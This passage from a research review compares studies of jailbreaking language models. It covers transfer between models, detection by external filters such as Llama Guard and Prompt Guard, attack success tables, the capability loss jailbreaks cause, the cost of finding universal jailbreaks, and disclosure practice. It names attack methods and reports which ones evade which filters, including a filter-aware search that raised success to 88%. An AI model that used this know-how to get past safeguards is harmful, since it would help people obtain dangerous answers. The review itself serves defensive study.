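Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on classifiers outside the model, which they can inspect and upgrade separately. This would not remove the problem entirely, because many of these classifiers are themselves language models, and one built from a similar model may represent a jailbreak in a similar way. However, the classifier has a simpler task, since it only has to classify the request, not answer it.

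Jailbreaks that work on many models might be easier to detect. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether jailbreaks made for large models also work on small ones, and whether defenders could use this. An operator could give each prompt to a small model first and check its answer for harm. The more models a jailbreak works on, the more likely it is to work on the small one too. This check would be less useful against requests that only a capable model can understand. In Chu and colleagues' tests, requests in Zulu succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4 but only 18% on Vicuna-7B.

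Chen and colleagues tested their first-token detector, FJD, on jailbreaks that GCG had built using several models at once so that they would transfer to others. FJD did about as well as a perplexity filter. The test compared detectors only on transferable jailbreaks, so it does not show whether less transferable ones would have been harder to catch.

### Transfer and detection compared across attacks

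Chu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether transferable jailbreaks are easier to stop, because they tested the same jailbreak methods for transfer and against defences. They wrote 160 questions in 16 categories that AI companies' policies prohibit. To test transfer, they made jailbreaks on Vicuna and tried them on eight other models. To test defences, they attacked each model directly, adding eight defences first one at a time and then all together.

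The table shows average attack success rates for the nine methods in both tests. "Uses a template" means the method modifies existing jailbreaks.

| Attack | Uses a template | Transferred from Vicuna | Direct, no defence | Direct, Prompt Guard | Direct, Llama Guard 3 | Direct, all eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 63% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 55% | 70% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
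| TAP | No | 54% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| DrAttack | No | 45% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 41% | 58% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| PAIR | No | 40% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| GCG | No | 35% | 57% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| AdvPrompter | No | 35% | 34% | 29% | 12% | 4% |
| COLD | No | 32% | 45% | 39% | 25% | 17% |

Across all nine methods, the transfer rate was only weakly correlated with the success rate against the eight combined defences (about −0.1). The two methods that transferred best, LAA and AutoDAN, failed completely against these defences, but TAP transferred almost as well as AutoDAN and still succeeded 19% of the time.

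Whether a jailbreak starts from a template predicts detection much better than whether it works on many models. The success rates of all three template-based methods fell to zero, while the other six methods kept rates of between 2% and 36%. Chu and colleagues also attribute this to templates, because jailbreaks derived from a fixed set of them look alike and differ from ordinary prompts. These jailbreaks are also long, averaging more than 300 tokens, which gives a detector plenty of text to recognise.

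The results for the two guards support this explanation. Prompt Guard, which is designed to detect attacks, stopped AutoDAN entirely but barely affected TAP. Against Llama Guard 3, which is designed to detect harmful content, AutoDAN and TAP had almost the same success rate, 36% and 38%. AutoDAN was therefore easier to detect only for a filter that recognised its template.

The transfer figures need careful reading because the eight other models answered 40% of the questions without any jailbreak. This baseline was high because several categories, such as political activities, covered requests that models often accept. After transfer, GCG and COLD prompts succeeded less often than this baseline. The effect of a transferred jailbreak is clearer for questions about illegal activities, where the average success rate rose from 3% to 26%.

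The defence test also used jailbreaks made for each model, not the ones transferred from Vicuna. A prompt that works on several models might be easier or harder to detect than the average prompt from the same program. Chu and colleagues measured how many attacks got past each defence but not how many harmless prompts it flagged, and running eight defences together probably raises many false alarms.

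### Whether harder-to-detect jailbreaks work less well

Xin and colleagues tested ten published attacks on seven models and passed the prompts and answers through six filters. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. They did not test whether jailbreaks made for one model worked on another, so their results are more informative about the trade-offs of avoiding detection than about transfer.

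Their main finding is that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. Prompt Guard cannot count towards this, because it also flagged every harmless prompt. These are the other five filters' results on requests without a jailbreak:

| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 77% | 5% |
| o3, as a judge | 99% | 14% |
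| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |

The next table shows how nine of the attacks did on Vicuna-7B. The last three columns give each filter's pass rate, the share of attempts it never flagged.

| Attack | Success with no filter | Pass rate: OpenAI | Pass rate: Llama Guard | Pass rate: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 38% | 9% | 0% |
| TAP | 88% | 34% | 10% | 1% |
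| ReNeLLM | 85% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 73% | 37% | 8% | 6% |
| DrAttack | 64% | 34% | 26% | 3% |
| DeepInception | 62% | 26% | 9% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | 49% | 21% | 6% | 1% |
| CodeChameleon | 12% | 81% | 45% | 0% |

These figures are consistent with each other, but some of the paper's other figures are not. For example, the paper reports that on Mistral-7B, Prompt Guard flags 100% of DeepInception prompts yet has a pass rate of 57%, which is impossible.

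The main finding still holds without Prompt Guard. The o3 judge missed at most 6% of attempts for any of the nine attacks in the table, and Llama Guard missed at most 10% for seven of them. The tenth attack, Crescendo, spreads a request over several messages. On GPT-4o, Llama Guard missed 4% of these attempts and o3 missed 1%. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per attempt, while Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds. The harmless prompts were not placed inside jailbreaks, so the false-positive rates do not show whether these filters responded to the harmful request or to the text around it.

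Counting an attack as detected if at least one filter catches it is also a generous standard, because an operator has to choose its filters before an attack arrives, and the best filter varied by attack. OpenAI's filter caught every Adaptive attempt but missed 81% of CodeChameleon's. Running all the filters together would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

The attack that Xin and colleagues call Adaptive is the same published method that Chu and colleagues call LAA. It was the most successful attack on Vicuna in both studies, and the best filters in each study caught it easily, but those filters differed between the studies. OpenAI's filter flagged every Adaptive attempt on Vicuna in Xin and colleagues' test but did not measurably reduce LAA's average success in Chu and colleagues' test. Prompt Guard flagged nearly all of Xin and colleagues' TAP prompts but stopped few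 of Chu and colleagues'. Different versions, settings or questions could explain these differences, so a result for one set-up of a filter may not apply to another.

Xin and colleagues argue that attacks able to avoid filters succeed less often. On Vicuna, the correlation between an attack's success with no filter and its pass rate with OpenAI's filter is about −0.7, which fits the argument. But the correlation weakens to about −0.2 without CodeChameleon, an attack that presents a request as a coding task with encoded text.

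CodeChameleon's low success on Vicuna may also reflect the limits of a small model. On GPT-4o with no filter, it succeeded 71% of the time, more often than every other attack except ReNeLLM. OpenAI's filter still missed 41% of the attempts, though Llama Guard missed only 13%. A disguise that makes most attempts fail on a weak model may cause far fewer failures on a stronger one.

In a further experiment, ordinary TAP succeeded 28.4% of the time against Mistral-7B with OpenAI's filter around it. When TAP also took the filter's verdict into account, success rose to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The search took 68% more rounds on average. The filter therefore made attacks slower and somewhat less successful, but they could still usually avoid detection and get a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues describe this test as preliminary, and it covers one attack, one model and one of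 the weaker filters in their comparison.

Filters in this study caught successful attempts as well as failed ones. On Mistral-7B, Llama Guard flagged 88% of the ReNeLLM prompts that succeeded and 69% of those that failed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* found the opposite pattern, with its detector catching failed attempts more often. Prompts that state the harmful request clearly may be easier both for the model to answer and for a content guard to recognise.

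### Loss of ability

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, because decoding a disguised request or writing a disguised answer adds to the model's task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options each. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

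Guessing at random would score 25%, so the model normally did 49.2 percentage points better than chance. It kept about 15% of that advantage under the more damaging attack and about half under the other. Someone using the more damaging attack to get help with a weapon would probably receive many wrong answers. The other attack leaves more of the model's ability intact, and a person with some expertise might recognise the errors.

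*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, gives this loss its name. Angell and colleagues cite it as evidence that jailbreaks can considerably reduce a model's abilities, and as a reason to check whether an answer contains useful harmful information, not just whether the model refused. They found that weaker judges often counted any non-refusal as a success, which made jailbreaks appear to transfer better than they did.

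This is better evidence for a trade-off than the pass rates are, at least for disguises that make the model do extra work. A hard-to-detect jailbreak can also be a readable prompt that misleads the model about the purpose of a request. The model then has nothing to decode, so there is less reason to expect a worse answer. The loss in answer quality may also shrink as models get better at handling unusual text.

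### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

How hard it is to find a jailbreak is another measure of how well developers have learned from public techniques. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into basic parts and built a toolkit that automatically recombines those parts. Timm and colleagues used it to build their 1,000 random jailbreaks and also ran 500 guided by experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

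*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. It was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that the cost for each would probably be more than $14,000.

That last figure is a statistical lower bound. Even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about one in 300 of all combinations could still work. The dollar amounts also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An expert could do better than random search, and on some models experts guiding the search found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

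Some of the successful jailbreaks used parts from public forums and code repositories that FAR.AI says a person could find in about 15 minutes. Every weakness involved a known class of attack for which defences already existed. The results therefore fit the argument about sharing only for developers who act on public information. The techniques that failed on two models were effective on the other two and required few resources.

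Even if one company detects a jailbreak that works on several models, an attacker can use the same prompt on a service with weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues more generally that security depends on the weakest leading model an attacker can reach.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has results for newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Against Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, 5.7% of attempts succeeded on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% succeeded on chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success on chemical weapons in ten attempts would be about 44% for Gemini 4 Neon and 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These results differ from FAR.AI's partly because a single harmful answer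 is much easier to get than a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of requests.

### Jailbreaks that stay private

A private jailbreak can transfer between models without appearing in a public collection. Its author may develop it on a downloaded model, where no company keeps a log, and use it only a few times on a hosted service. Public datasets and forum searches would then not include it, and filters trained on shared templates would have no examples of it. AISI's experts and the testers who broke Anthropic's classifiers found universal jailbreaks of this kind, though they reported them to the developers.

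Filters that check for harmful content can still catch a private jailbreak, but its author avoids the extra risk of detection that comes from other people using copies.

Even people who want to report a jailbreak may find it difficult. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report one. Both run bug-bounty programmes for jailbreaks that elicit answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers. Developers listen to its reports, but they may dispute how serious a finding is, they set their own timetable for fixes, and they do not guarantee that they will act. A jailbreak can therefore remain missing from a company's training data even after its discoverer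 has tried to report it.

A common scale might help settle some of the disputes about severity. Anthropic published an early draft of one, which it had worked on with partner organisations, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build leading AI models, proposed a rating system similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use.

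Standardised jailbreaks score higher on two of those criteria, scope and ease of use. A template that anyone can paste into a chatbot would get a higher grade for ease of use than a method that takes an expert seven hours, even if filters could soon detect its wording. An operator deciding what to fix first would need to know both the grade and whether its own filters already catch the jailbreak.
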